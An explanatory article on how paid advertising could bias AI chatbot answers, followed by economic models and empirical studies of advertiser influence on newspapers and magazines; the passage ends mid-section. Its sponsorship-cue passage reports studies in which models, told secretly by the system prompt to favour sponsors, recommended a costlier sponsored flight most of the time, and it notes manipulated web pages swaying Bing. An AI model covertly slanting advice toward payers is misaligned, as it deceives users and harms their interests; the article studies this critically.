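# Advertising in AI chatbot answers: what advertiser-funded media predicts about bias, and what auction design can prevent

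## What an ad in a chatbot answer is, and what counts as bias

Advertising in AI chatbots means charging companies to appear in or beside a chatbot's replies, or to influence what the replies say. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. These models cost a lot to run, and most large consumer internet companies cover such costs with advertising. Meta, for example, earned more than 97% of its 2023 revenue from ads (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024, *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*).

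By May 2026, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries on its search pages) all carried ads, while Anthropic had pledged to keep its chatbot Claude free of them. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed the companies' documentation and found a cautious approach, with ads labelled and visually separate from the answer. Academic proposals go much further and include auctions in which advertisers bid on the wording of the answer.

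### Four routes from a payment to a reply

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which of two flights to book, both leaving the same morning for the same city. Flight A costs $200. Flight B costs $380, and its airline is willing to pay to advertise it.

The airline could buy a labelled box. The model writes its answer, say "Book Flight A, it is $180 cheaper", and the platform then puts an ad for Flight B underneath. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* describes labelled ads like this and commits the company to "answer independence", meaning that ads do not influence the answers. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) calls such ads static, because every viewer sees the same content and the platform's own output is unchanged.

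It could pay for a passage inside the text instead. In *Online Advertisements with LLMs*, Feizi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) took ChatGPT's answer to a question about how a computer's processor and memory interact, and told the model to promote "laptop L of brand B" in it. The model repeated the technical explanation word for word, then added a sentence praising the laptop's powerful processor and ample memory. For the flight question, the model would keep the advice to book Flight A and add a line about the legroom on Flight B. Unless the platform adds a label, nothing marks where the advice ends and the ad begins.

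A sponsorship cue, by contrast, is a hidden instruction to favour a sponsor. The chatbot's operator writes it in the system prompt, text that the model receives before the user's message and that the user normally never sees. For example, the prompt can say that certain airlines are sponsors and that the model should favour them. Nobody supplies any ad copy, and how far the reply leans towards the sponsor depends on the model. *Ads in AI Chatbots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on almost exactly this flight choice, and most of them recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) found that the central claims held up in a replication.

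Finally, money can change the model's choice of words, through an auction or training. In the auction Soumalias and colleagues designed, the platform generates a batch of candidate replies, and the values advertisers report make some more likely to reach the user. In their example, a user asks how to learn a musical instrument online, and the reply lists two advertisers, MusicMastery and InstaTune, as if they were ordinary suggestions. It says InstaTune offers "apps, software, and games", which was not in the one-line description the advertiser supplied. When the model generating the candidates had no information about the advertisers, the reply recommended regular practice and a good teacher and named no company. Qiu and Mei know of no commercial system that publicly documents an open auction for generated text.

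Ads can also bias a model through training, which is slower and harder to see. AI companies tune their models on people's reactions to earlier replies. Wu and Bao warn that if those replies contain unlabeled ads, the model may learn to favor the sponsor in later answers, with nothing to distinguish the sponsored content from the rest.

### The no-ad answer

A language model can answer the flight question differently each time it is asked. In 100 replies, it might recommend Flight A 80 times and Flight B 20 times. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply gives the probability of that reply. Soumalias and colleagues therefore treat a language model as a probability distribution over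 complete replies.

The no-ad answer is the answer, or the spread of possible answers, that the same model would give to the same question if no advertiser had paid. Answer bias is a shift away from it that advertisers' money causes. The shift can be in what the reply recommends, and also in what it includes, leaves out or praises. Qiu and Mei write a very similar idea as a difference between two probabilities:

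effect = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

In this formula, x is the product, u is the user's preferences and c is the conversation so far. The term do(π) means that someone intervenes in how the system produces its reply, for instance by paying, and do(∅) means that no one does. If a payment raises Flight B's chance of being recommended from 20% to 50%, the effect is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.

Besides answer bias, their notion of commercial influence covers platforms that favour their own products and sellers who, without paying the platform, manipulate the web pages a chatbot reads. They cite an experiment in which manipulated web content made Bing 2.5 times more likely to recommend a particular camera. A complete ban on ads would not stop this kind of influence, so the no-ad answer may already contain some of it.

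A single reply is almost never enough to tell whether payment changed a recommendation. If the chatbot recommends Flight B, the payment may be the reason, or the reply may be one of the 20 in 100 that would have recommended Flight B anyway. Telling the two apart requires comparing many replies with the payment to many without it. The platform can do this, but a user has only one reply, and an outside researcher usually cannot get replies without the payment.

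Omissions are even harder to detect. A chatbot can recommend Flight A as often as usual but leave out that Flight B has a long layover. Qiu and Mei give the example of a reply about retirement savings that leans gently towards actively managed funds over index funds. The reply has no brand name to find and no sentence to label as sponsored, and every statement in it may be true.

### Biased answers and wrong answers

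The no-ad answer can itself be poor. For example, the model might recommend Flight A because it has overlooked that the flight lands 60 miles outside the city. If a sponsor's payment moves the recommendation to Flight B, the answer is still biased even though the user is better off. A bad recommendation is an error rather than bias if nobody paid for it.

Feizi and colleagues run into this difficulty when they try to predict whether users will be satisfied with a reply that carries an ad. They consider measuring the distance between that reply and the original, which makes sense if the original is the best reply available. Since it may not be, they also suggest learning from what users do, such as whether they ask the chatbot to regenerate the answer.

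Wu and Bao set their standard in terms of usefulness. If U measures how useful a reply is, they require

U(reply with ads) ≥ α · U(reply without ads)

for some α above 0 and no greater than 1. With α at 0.9, the platform may sacrifice a tenth of the answer's usefulness. This is a sensible floor, but it does not limit bias. Take two flights that are equally good and equally cheap, and let money decide which of them the user hears about. The reply passes the test even with α at 1. The user loses little, and the airline that did not pay may lose a great deal.

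Measuring bias against the answer the chatbot would have given without ads isolates the effect of the advertising money. It also avoids having to decide which answer is best, such as which flight a traveler should book. But someone has to choose the baseline. If the training data includes ads, the proper comparison is with a model trained without them, and the company may never have built one.

### Putting a number on the shift

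An auction that sells influence over text needs some measure of how far the text has moved. Soumalias and colleagues take the model as it was before any bid, which they call the reference model, and penalise departures from it using the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). If Q is the distribution of replies without ads and P the distribution with them, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

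where the sum runs over every possible reply y. In words: for each reply, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

With only two possible replies the sum is short. Let Q be 80% for Flight A and 20% for Flight B, and let payments move the split to 50–50. Then D = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223. Other shifts give these values:

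| Chance of recommending B without ads | Chance with ads | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.028 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.223 |
| 20% | 100% | 1.609 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 2.761 |

Small nudges score low on this measure. A shift of 30 points scores about eight times as high as a shift of 10. Promoting something the model would hardly ever have mentioned scores high, as the last row shows. This matters for advertising because an ordinary model rarely names specific brands on its own, as Soumalias and colleagues observe.

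The measure is not symmetric, so it is only loosely a distance. Swapping P and Q in the worked example gives 0.193 instead of 0.223. The measure also does not account for meaning. If the two possible replies were "Flight A is cheap" and "Flight A is inexpensive", a move from 80–20 to 50–50 would still score 0.223, even though the change would make no difference to users.

### Honest bids and honest answers

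An auction has an allocation rule, which turns bids into an outcome, and a payment rule, which sets what each bidder pays. Say three airlines bid $5, $3 and $2 for the box under the flight answer. The bids are sealed, so no airline can see its rivals' bids. The allocation rule gives the box to the highest bidder. *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) proposed charging the winner the second-highest bid, which here is $3.

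The reason for this rule is that an airline can't gain by lying about what the box is worth to it. Roughgarden (2010), in *How To Think About Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, defines a bidder's gain as the value of the item minus the price, or zero if the bidder loses. Suppose the three bids are honest. The winner gains $2, and would gain the same from any other bid above $3, because its own bid does not set its price. If it bids below $3, it loses the box and the $2 gain. The airline that values the box at $3 could win by bidding $6, but it would then pay $5 for something worth $3 to it. If the winner had to pay its own bid, an honest bid would gain it nothing, so it would try to guess its rivals' bids and bid just above the highest.

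An auction is incentive compatible, or truthful, when each advertiser does best by bidding what the ad is worth to it. It is individually rational when a truthful bidder never expects to lose by taking part. The second-price auction has both properties, since losers pay nothing and the winner never pays more than it bid. Individual rationality is harder to secure when the text is for sale. An airline that stays out of an auction for an ad box only goes without the box, but if it stays out of an auction over the wording, the reply may praise its rival, which can leave it worse off than if there were no auction.

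Both properties concern the exchange between advertisers and the platform. Whether advertisers report honestly to the platform is a separate question from whether users get honest answers from the platform's model. Soumalias and colleagues note that advertisers may misreport what they want and that what they want generally conflicts with what the user wants. Their design handles these problems separately, with a payment rule for the misreporting and the KL penalty for the conflict.

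Honest bids and honest answers can each exist without the other. A platform could hold a second-price auction for the recommendation itself. Suppose the airline behind Flight B bids $5, its true value, and pays $3, and the model then tells every user to book Flight B. That auction is incentive compatible and individually rational, but it raises the chance that a user is told to book Flight B from 20% to 100%. Another platform could sell the ad box under a finished answer and charge the winner its own bid. The airlines would bid less than the box is worth to them, but the model would still recommend Flight A in 80 replies out of 100, unless the platform's wish to keep its advertisers influenced the model some other way.

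## Why a publisher paid by advertisers might change its content

A chatbot company that sells only the ad space below a finished answer still wants its advertisers to come back. Newspapers have had the same incentive since the 19th century, and economists have modelled when it leads a publisher to soften or drop a story. They call coverage slanted to suit advertisers "commercial media bias".

### The price of a story

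Suppose a newspaper discovers that a carmaker's brakes are faulty. The carmaker spends $300,000 a year on ads in the paper and will take that money elsewhere if the story runs. If the paper drops the story, 2,000 readers will eventually leave because they notice that it goes easy on carmakers. Each reader brings in $100 a year, $60 from the subscription and $40 from other advertisers. The paper would therefore lose $200,000 a year by dropping the story but keep $300,000 in ads, so a publisher interested only in profit would drop it.

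If the other advertisers paid $100 per reader instead of $40, the same 2,000 readers would be worth $320,000, and the publisher would print the story. The carmaker's money gives the publisher a reason to stay silent, but it also has a reason to keep readers happy when its other advertising revenue grows with readership. Much of the economic debate is about which incentive is stronger.

### Competing for readers

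Ellman and Germano (2006), in *What Do the Papers Sell?*, put both effects into one model. A newspaper chooses a cover price p and how accurately to cover a topic, from r = 0 (no useful coverage) to r = 1 (full coverage). All readers prefer accuracy. Advertisers want readers who are in a mood to buy, and accurate coverage can spoil the mood, as a report on animal rights might for a cosmetics ad. Each reader is worth 1 − t·r to an advertiser, where t measures how much the coverage hurts. The newspaper keeps a share of this value, half in their examples. With no competitor it earns

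profit = N · ( p + ½ · A · (1 − t·r) )

where N is the number of readers and A the amount of advertising.

Their example has two equally large groups of readers. Keen readers value full accuracy at 1, but buy the newspaper only if its value to them exceeds the price by at least 3/8. Casual readers value full accuracy at only 1/8 and buy whenever the price is no higher than the newspaper's value to them. Let t be ½. The publisher can sell full accuracy to the keen readers alone at a price of 5/8, which earns 0.625 + 0.25A. Or it can cut accuracy to 3/7 and the price to 3/56, so that everyone buys, and earn 0.107 + 0.786A. When A is 0.5, full accuracy earns more, 0.75 against 0.50. When A is 2, it earns less, 1.13 against 1.68. Cutting accuracy becomes more profitable once A passes 0.97. Once A reaches 4, the newspaper is free and its accuracy is 3/8, the lowest that keen readers will accept.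 The publisher cuts accuracy without any threat from advertisers, because a less accurate, cheaper newspaper brings in more advertising money.

Competition from a second newspaper can push accuracy back up. Suppose two free papers share the readers equally at an accuracy of 3/8. If one raises its accuracy to 0.4, each reader's value to an advertiser falls from 0.8125 to 0.8, but the paper now has all the readers instead of half. Its rival has to follow. Neither can cut its price below zero, so they keep competing on accuracy until both reach 1. In the two-group example, this happens whenever A is at least 0.97, the same level at which a monopoly would start cutting accuracy. With less advertising than that, one paper sells full accuracy at a high price while the other covers the topic less fully or not at all.

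So two competing papers can become more accurate as advertising grows, even though every advertiser would prefer them to be less accurate. This result depends on the price floor. If publishers can in effect pay people to read, for instance by bundling the paper with coupons, the less accurate paper earns more from advertisers and can afford bigger coupons. With enough advertising, accuracy then falls to zero in both papers. Ellman and Germano add that papers compete on accuracy again if coupons cost them much more than readers think the coupons are worth. A chatbot company could similarly use ad money to attract users with free access to a more expensive model.

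### When an advertiser can threaten

The good effect of competition also disappears if advertisers can commit themselves in advance. Ellman and Germano add an opening stage in which each advertiser names a maximum accuracy and promises to buy no ads from any paper that exceeds it. A paper that becomes more accurate than its rival still wins all the readers, but it loses all the advertisers who made the promise. In the same two-group example, accuracy comes out as follows:

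| Amount of advertising (A) | One paper | Two papers | Two papers, advertisers who can commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.38 |

The advertisers do not have to conspire, because those that dislike the same topic each do best by setting the same limit. But if the others are lenient, a strict advertiser only shuts itself out of the papers.

An advertiser's promise to withdraw is hard to make believable, because the advertiser would also lose access to the readers. A reputation for withdrawing makes the promise more believable. Chrysler's ad agency sent publishers a letter telling them to alert the company in advance to "any and all editorial content that encompasses sexual, political, social issues", in time for Chrysler to reschedule its ads, and to sign and return a copy, according to the National Association of Science Writers in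 *The Inside Story of Editors' Clash With Advertisers*. The letter went to 100 magazines. It became public in 1997, along with the news that Esquire had decided not to run a piece of fiction because it might offend Chrysler, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Say No to Advertisers as Editors*.

Chrysler dropped the demand after the outcry. The magazine publishers' association adopted a policy against showing advertisers text before publication, but its president said that sales staff would keep talking to advertisers about upcoming features (Los Angeles Times' *Chrysler Agrees Not to Drive Over the Line*). Chrysler was unusual mainly in how bluntly it made its demand. Internet News' *Controversy on Your Site?* (1998) reported an American Association of Advertising Agencies survey in which 94% of national advertisers wanted notice of controversial content, though only 36% thought they had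 any influence over it. The oil company BP later made a demand much like Chrysler's, according to PR Watch's *BP*.

In the model, publishers respect advertisers' limits, so advertisers never have to carry out the threat to withdraw their ads. If advertisers rarely withdraw, that is therefore weak evidence that they lack influence, because withdrawals would also be rare if every editor had learned what advertisers would not accept. Ellman and Germano cite NBC, which lost its Coca-Cola contracts in 1970 after a documentary on the company's working conditions in Florida. The network then stopped making documentaries on controversial domestic issues that involved an important advertiser.

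### Silence without a threat

Germano and Meier (2010), in *Concentration and self-censorship in commercial media*, find that every outlet in a market may avoid reporting news that hurts advertisers' sales, even when advertisers make no threats. They assume that companies spend a fixed share of their sales on advertising and divide it among outlets by audience size. A story that puts people off the advertised products, such as one on the dangers of smoking, therefore reduces the advertising money available to all the outlets.

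Smaller outlets have more reason than larger ones to publish a story that would reduce ad spending. Suppose spending would fall by $2 million if everyone read the story. An outlet with half the audience and half of all ad revenue would cause a $1 million fall by publishing it, and would lose $500,000 itself. An outlet with a tenth of each would cause a $200,000 fall and lose $20,000. The smaller outlet's loss is a twenty-fifth of the larger one's, while the number of readers it could gain by being accurate is a fifth, in proportion to its audience.

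The model has a threshold. All outlets ignore the topic completely if their number is below

ψ · t / v

where ψ is the fraction by which full coverage would cut sales, v is how much readers value accuracy on the topic, and t now measures how strongly they cling to their favourite outlet. With ψ and v both at 0.1 and t at 5, the threshold is five. Four outlets would all stay silent, and six would all report fully. If t is 10, the threshold doubles and nine outlets would stay silent. The formula makes topics that readers care little about especially vulnerable, including those that matter to them mostly as citizens.

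If the six outlets belong to three companies, they all go silent again. An owner counts the loss to all its outlets, and readers who leave one may move to another that it owns. In the main version of the model, silence is more likely when each owner has more outlets. In a standard alternative that Germano and Meier also try, only the number of owners matters. They concede that there is little evidence on ownership and commercial bias.

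In the model, outlets funded entirely by readers report fully even when there are only two of them, since a fall in advertised sales costs them nothing. If a story that appears anywhere soon reaches everyone, silence can persist with any number of outlets, because a report by even a small one would cut ad spending across the whole market. Full reporting can also persist in that case, so the model does not predict which would happen.

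### When advertisers disagree

Competitors of the carmaker with faulty brakes might want the story published. *Competition and Commercial Media Bias* (Blasco and Sobbrio, 2011) models a contest between a firm with a bad product and a firm with a good one, each of which can pay the same outlet. The outlet can hide the fault but cannot invent one. Hiding it would lose the outlet some readers in the next period, so without any payment it would publish.

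Suppose two companies make bicycle helmets, and one company's helmets crack. A magazine has 100,000 readers, a tenth of whom buy a helmet each year. While both brands are on sale, each maker earns $10 a year per helmet buyer. If the magazine hides the fault, a tenth of its readers leave after the first year. Over two years, hiding the fault is worth $10 × (10,000 + 9,000) = $190,000 to the maker of the faulty helmets, so that is the most it will pay the magazine to do so.

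The good maker also earns $190,000 if the magazine stays silent. If the story comes out, the good maker has the market to itself and earns, say, $20 per buyer, or $400,000 over the two years. It will therefore pay up to $210,000 to have the story published, which is enough to outbid its rival. If it earned only $15 per buyer, it would pay no more than $110,000. The magazine would then hide the fault unless the 10,000 readers it would lose by doing so were worth at least $80,000, or $8 each.

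So far the story has hurt only the bad maker. Suppose it also makes people wary of helmets in general, and a fifth of buyers drop out. With the profit per buyer back at $20, the good maker's earnings from exposure fall to $320,000, and it will pay only $130,000 to have the story published. The bad maker outbids it by $60,000, and the story is not published. In this example, a fall of just over 5% in the number of buyers is enough to change the outcome. Where the news hurts every maker badly enough, as with evidence that smoking kills, no maker will pay for publication. Blasco and Sobbrio therefore advise regulators to watch the topics on which advertisers agree.

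Germano and Meier reach the same conclusion in a different way. If accurate coverage lowers some advertisers' sales and raises others', the effects offset each other, and fewer outlets are needed to keep the news accurate.

More competition between advertisers can make an outlet less likely to report bad news about their products. In a crowded market, eliminating one rival raises the profit of the maker of a good product very little, so it has less reason to pay the outlet to expose a bad one. This can lead the outlet to withhold bad news when the products are similar enough for it to spread from one to another. *Paying positive to go negative* (Blasco, Pin and Sobbrio, 2016) develops the argument in a fuller model, and its results hold with several outlets and with advertisers of unequal strength.

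A chatbot funded by advertisers is more likely to omit information that hurts a whole industry than information that hurts only one company. If one airline wants its long layover left out of the answer, a competitor may pay to have it mentioned, but neither airline will pay for an answer that recommends the train.

### Advertising as a source of independence

The opposing view is that somebody has to pay for the news, and advertisers may be better funders than the alternatives. Petrova (2009), in *Newspapers and Parties*, tested this view on American newspapers of the 1880s. Most of them had an official tie to the Republicans or the Democrats. Parties rewarded loyal papers with access to their politicians and contracts to print new laws. In Brooklyn, four official party papers shared up to $100,000 a year from these contracts, about $1.5 million in 2000 dollars. In return, the papers had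 to support the party's decisions. When the Detroit Free Press refused to back the Democrats' presidential candidate in 1872, it risked losing its official status, and its editor had to raise money to buy out a co-owner who objected.

Advertising can break this arrangement. For example, a party might pay a paper $5,000 a year for slanted coverage that drives away 2,000 readers. If advertisers pay $2 a year per reader, the paper loses $4,000 in advertising and stays loyal to the party. If they pay $3, it loses $6,000 and would earn more by being independent.

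Petrova followed 7,319 newspapers from 1880 to 1885 using an advertising agency's annual catalogues, which listed each paper's ad rates, circulation and political affiliation. Papers were more likely to call themselves independent where advertisers paid more per reader. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in local ad rates was associated with a 2.2 to 5.8 percentage point higher chance that a paper was independent. She calculates that rising ad rates account for about a third of the growth in independent papers in her data between 1881 and 1886. New papers were also more likely to start out independent where ad rates were high.

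Rich towns might have had both high ad rates and a taste for independent papers. To rule this out, Petrova used local advertising rules in Massachusetts, which changed ad rates for an unrelated reason. A scandal in 1873 over a patent medicine advertisement painted on a rock near Niagara Falls had prompted a wave of these rules. Limits on outdoor advertising sent business to newspapers, while limits on handing out papers and leaflets in the street took it away. With Boston excluded as an outlier, each standard deviation increase in the ad rates that these rules produced raised the chance that a paper was independent by 6 to 10 percentage points. The direction supports her argument, but the estimates rest on 128 observations, and one estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The version published in 2011 adds evidence from the timing of large changes in ad rates.

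Her results also show where the argument weakens. Independent dailies had more readers than party dailies, as the theory requires, but independent weeklies had fewer, and weeklies made up about 90% of the sample. Independence was rarer in county capitals, where parties had more printing money to hand out, and in the presidential election years of 1880 and 1884. If readers pay little attention to slant, the theory predicts that more advertising makes papers less independent, because it means a bigger audience that does not mind the slant, which makes a paper more worth buying for a party.

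Her data measure newspapers' independence from political parties but not how they treated their advertisers, so a newspaper could count as independent while covering its advertisers leniently. Blasco and Sobbrio contrast this "liberal" view of advertising with a "regulatory" one that stresses pressure from advertisers, and the evidence is consistent with both. For chatbots, the effect of advertising depends on which income it replaces. Ads could free a chatbot from a government or an owner with an agenda, but they would make a chatbot funded by subscriptions less dependent on its users.

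### Reputation as a check

In all these models, the fear of losing readers restrains the publisher. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) shows how strong this restraint can be when readers know how biased each outlet is. If two owners compete and both want to sway their readers, everyone chooses the less biased outlet, and the bias disappears even if both owners lean the same way.

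Readers often don't know how biased an outlet is. Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) considers readers who must judge an outlet's quality from its reports. The outlet's wish for a good reputation can then itself cause bias, because it can seem more reliable by reporting what readers already believe. Suppose you are 90% sure that a helmet is safe. You think a magazine is equally likely to be reliable, in which case it is always right, or a guesser that is right half the time. If it reports a fault, your estimate of the chance that it is reliable drops from 50% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. If it calls the helmet safe, your estimate rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%.

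Later evidence corrects this. If the helmets start to crack, you know that a magazine that called them safe was guessing, and your trust in one that reported the fault rises to 67%. Reputation is therefore a good check when the truth comes out and readers can connect it to what they were told. A traveller will find out that their flight lands 60 miles from the city, but an investor may not find out that their chatbot never mentioned a cheaper fund.

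### What distortion depends on

The models disagree about the net effect of advertising, but they point to the same few conditions:

- The size of the advertiser. A company that supplies a large part of a platform's revenue can make an honest answer unprofitable. Many small advertisers can have the same effect if they dislike the same content.
- Whether it can credibly threaten to leave. An auction weakens the threat, because the next-highest bidder takes the empty slot and the platform loses only the difference in price.
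- Whether advertisers want the same thing left out. Rivals may pay to expose each other's faults, but not those of their whole industry.
- Competition between separately owned outlets. It helps most when people switch easily, and less when companies can compete with gifts instead of accuracy.
- Whether readers can detect the slant. If they cannot, Ellman and Germano's model predicts extreme bias from any amount of advertising. Newspaper readers can at least compare two papers' coverage of the same event. A chatbot user usually has only the one reply.

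## What studies of newspapers, magazines and reviews have measured

Economists test whether advertisers get better coverage by comparing records of who bought ads in a publication with what the publication printed. In most of these studies advertisers get better coverage, sometimes only slightly better, but it is harder to show that their ad spending is the reason.

### Why advertisers might get good coverage anyway

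Suppose a camera magazine recommends 30% of the cameras made by its advertisers and 15% of other cameras. The magazine may be favouring its advertisers, but the gap could also have other causes. A company whose camera has just won a rave review has a good reason to advertise in that magazine, so the coverage may have brought in the ads, which is called reverse causation. Makers of better cameras may also have more money for ads. And if most readers photograph weddings, makers of wedding cameras will advertise there, and an honest editor will write about those cameras.

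An experiment could separate these explanations by assigning ads to companies at random, but publishers don't sell ads that way. An outside event can have a similar effect, but *What do ads buy?* (Gambaro and Puglisi, 2015) points out that such events are rare. It cites a study of American magazines after the ban on televised cigarette ads took effect in 1971. The ban pushed tobacco companies into magazines for reasons unrelated to what the magazines printed about smoking. Kenneth Warner and Linda Goldenhar reported in 1989 that coverage of the dangers of smoking then fell most in magazines that depended on cigarette ads. Most other researchers have had no such event to study, so they have had to rule out explanations other than advertiser influence one at a time.

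### Which funds a magazine recommends

Mutual funds make a good test of advertising's influence because an outsider can see most of what an honest editor would consider, such as a fund's costs and past returns. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, studied the funds that five American publications mentioned between 1997 and 2002. In an average year, Money magazine's list of 100 recommended funds included at least one fund from 84% of the companies that had spent more than $1 million on ads in the magazine over the previous 12 months, compared with 7% of companies that had not advertised. Part of this gap arises because big advertisers run more funds. But a single fund from a big advertiser still had a 3.0% chance of making the list, against 1.3% for a fund from a company that did not advertise.

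Reuter and Zitzewitz then allowed for differences in the funds' returns, costs, sales charges, sizes and ratings. They also allowed for each company's total ad spending, which separates companies that advertise heavily everywhere from those that advertise in one particular magazine. All three personal finance magazines still favoured their advertisers, but the two newspapers did not:

| Publication | Share of ad revenue from fund companies | Average fund's chance of a positive mention | Added chance per $1 million of ads |
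|---|---|---|---|
| Kiplinger's | 28% | 0.08% | 0.1 points |
| SmartMoney | 16% | 0.2% | 0.2 points |
| Money | 15% | 0.5% | 0.2 points |
| Wall Street Journal | 3.8% | – | none found |
| New York Times | 1.1% | – | none found |

In SmartMoney, $1 million of advertising by a fund company roughly doubled each of its funds' chances of a positive mention. Reuter and Zitzewitz then used their estimates to predict each magazine's choices with and without the influence of ads. The two predictions differed on eight or nine of the 100 funds on Money's list, and on more than a fifth of the positive mentions in Kiplinger's and SmartMoney.

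The two newspapers depend much less on fund companies, so the lack of an effect there fits the economic models. The test was also weaker for the newspapers, because the Times data came from a weekly column that profiled about 200 funds in all, and the Journal data came from a news column in which a mention was not always praise.

Reverse causation occurs in this market, since fund companies tended to buy more ads in a magazine after it praised them and fewer after it criticised them. Reuter and Zitzewitz therefore used only ads bought before the recommendation. But a company that a magazine has always liked may have been advertising there for years, so they also tried to predict each magazine's choices from the ads that companies had bought in the other two magazines. They got similar results, even though an ad in SmartMoney is unlikely to be a reward for praise in Money. Companies that had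 started advertising in Money in the six months before the list came out were also more likely to appear on it than companies that had not.

Readers' interests are also a less likely explanation, because ads in Kiplinger's and SmartMoney raised the number of positive mentions significantly more than the number of negative ones. If people simply wanted to read about the companies whose ads they saw, advertisers would get more criticism as well as more praise. The magazines also don't seem to have known something about advertisers' funds that the data missed, since allowing for the funds' later returns made little difference. Reuter and Zitzewitz concede that readers of all three magazines might share a preference for certain companies that these checks would miss, but they think advertisers' influence is the most likely explanation.

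The bias seems to have cost readers little. A positive mention in one of the magazines brought a fund 7% to 8% more money over the next year, but funds that made the lists because of ads later performed about as well as the funds they displaced. This is partly because the magazines weren't good at picking funds. Readers of Kiplinger's and SmartMoney would have done better if the magazines had listed the cheapest funds of each type. A former fund reporter admitted in Fortune that reporters wrote excitedly about hot funds while investing their own money in "sensible index funds."

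Reuter and Zitzewitz treat the magazines' neglect of fund costs as an honest difference of opinion about how to choose funds. But they add that it might be a favour to advertisers, since articles that stressed costs would make ads for expensive funds less effective. If so, readers lost more than a comparison of advertisers with non-advertisers suggests, because that comparison would miss a slant that every magazine dependent on fund ads could have shared.

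Taking no advertising did not guarantee good advice either. The magazine Consumer Reports accepts no ads, yet the American stock funds it recommended underperformed the average by 0.13 percentage points a month. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for risk.

### How favouritism can happen without a lie

Another former reporter told Reuter and Zitzewitz how one of the magazines chose funds. Reporters first searched a database for funds that met their criteria. They then picked from the results, partly based on whether they knew someone senior at the fund company they could quote. Large advertisers often made a point of meeting reporters when they visited the magazine on business. A magazine that chooses funds this way can favour its advertisers without anyone ordering it to, even though every fund it recommends meets the criteria.

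Wine ratings show a similar process. Reuter compared Wine Spectator, which sells ads, with Wine Advocate, which does not. Advertisers' wines scored slightly higher in Wine Spectator than their Wine Advocate ratings would predict, even though Wine Spectator says its tasters do not know whose wine they are drinking. About half the difference came from wines the magazine had chosen to retaste. The rest might reflect a difference in taste between the magazines.

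A second tasting can raise a wine's published score even if both tastings are honest. Suppose a wine is equally likely to score 86 or 90 on any given day, for an average of 88. If the magazine tastes it twice and prints the better score, the wine gets 90 three times out of four, and its average published score rises to 89. A chatbot company could do the same by generating two answers and showing the user the one more favorable to an advertiser, though the model might have given either answer without any ads.

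### Test scores for cars

Car tests should leave less room for favouritism, because much of a car's quality can be measured. In *Media Bias and Advertising*, Dewenter and Heimeshoff (2014) collected the comparison tests that the German magazine Auto, Motor und Sport ran from 1992 to 2007, which gave them usable scores for about 1,100 cars. They asked whether advertisers' cars scored higher than their price, horsepower, boot size, body type and other features would predict.

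To deal with reverse causation, Dewenter and Heimeshoff looked for changes in advertising that the magazine's verdicts had not caused. Carmakers advertise more when they are about to launch a model, and perhaps also when sales disappoint. The researchers therefore used launches and new car registrations to predict each maker's advertising relative to its competitors, and tested whether the predicted advertising, rather than the actual advertising, was associated with higher scores. This method, called instrumental variables, works only if launches and registrations affect test scores solely through advertising.

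Cars from makers with more predicted advertising scored higher. But a carmaker with new models may score well because its cars are new, in ways that horsepower and boot size do not capture. Dewenter and Heimeshoff say that fully independent predictors of advertising are hard to find, and that reviews might affect both of the ones they used.

The size of the effect is unclear because the study's text defines the score as a number of points, while its appendix defines it as the logarithm of that number. If it is a logarithm, a rise of one percentage point in a maker's relative advertising would increase its scores by between 10% and 25%, which is implausibly large. If it is a number of points, the same rise would add a fifth of a point at most. In two of the three versions of the analysis, cars with bigger boots also score significantly lower, which suggests that the comparisons between cars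 are poorly controlled. The study is therefore better evidence that advertising affects scores than of how large the effect is.

Car magazines also choose which cars to test. *More ads, more revs?* (Dewenter and Heimeshoff, 2012) found that German car magazines were more likely to review a maker's cars if the maker advertised more. A reader who looks only at the review scores would miss this advantage.

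### How much newspapers write about advertisers

Newspapers also have to choose what to cover. Italian journalists told Gambaro and Puglisi that they each received 20 to 40 press releases a day and used one or two. Gambaro and Puglisi counted the articles that mentioned 13 large and medium-sized companies in six Italian newspapers in 2006 and 2007. When a company spent €75,000 more a month on ads in a newspaper, that newspaper mentioned it in about eight more articles a month, compared with an average of about 30.

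Some of the companies owned part of a newspaper, including Fiat, which had a significant stake in La Stampa. The estimate of eight articles accounts for these links, and for lasting differences in how often each company is in the news and how much each newspaper writes about business.

Gambaro and Puglisi's best evidence comes from the days after press releases. A press release gives different newspapers the same news at the same time, so the importance of the news cannot explain why one newspaper responds more than another. Coverage of a company rose more in newspapers where it had bought more ads the month before. This held even when they compared each newspaper's coverage of a company only with its coverage of the same company at other times, which rules out a lasting affinity between the two as the explanation.

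The main weakness is that the researchers counted articles without judging whether they were favorable. An article about a company's scandal counts the same as one about its success, so the result shows that advertisers get more coverage, but not that the coverage is more positive. Newspapers also wrote more about a company after a big move in its share price, and ads seemed to strengthen this response only when the price had risen. This hints that advertisers get more favorable coverage, but the evidence for a difference between rises and falls is weak.

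### How kindly they write about them

In *A Friendly Turn*, Focke, Niessen-Ruenzi and Ruenzi (2014) also measured the tone of about 1.6 million articles on 4,009 companies in 41 American newspapers from 1999 to 2012. They counted the words in each article that appeared on a list of negative words designed for financial texts.

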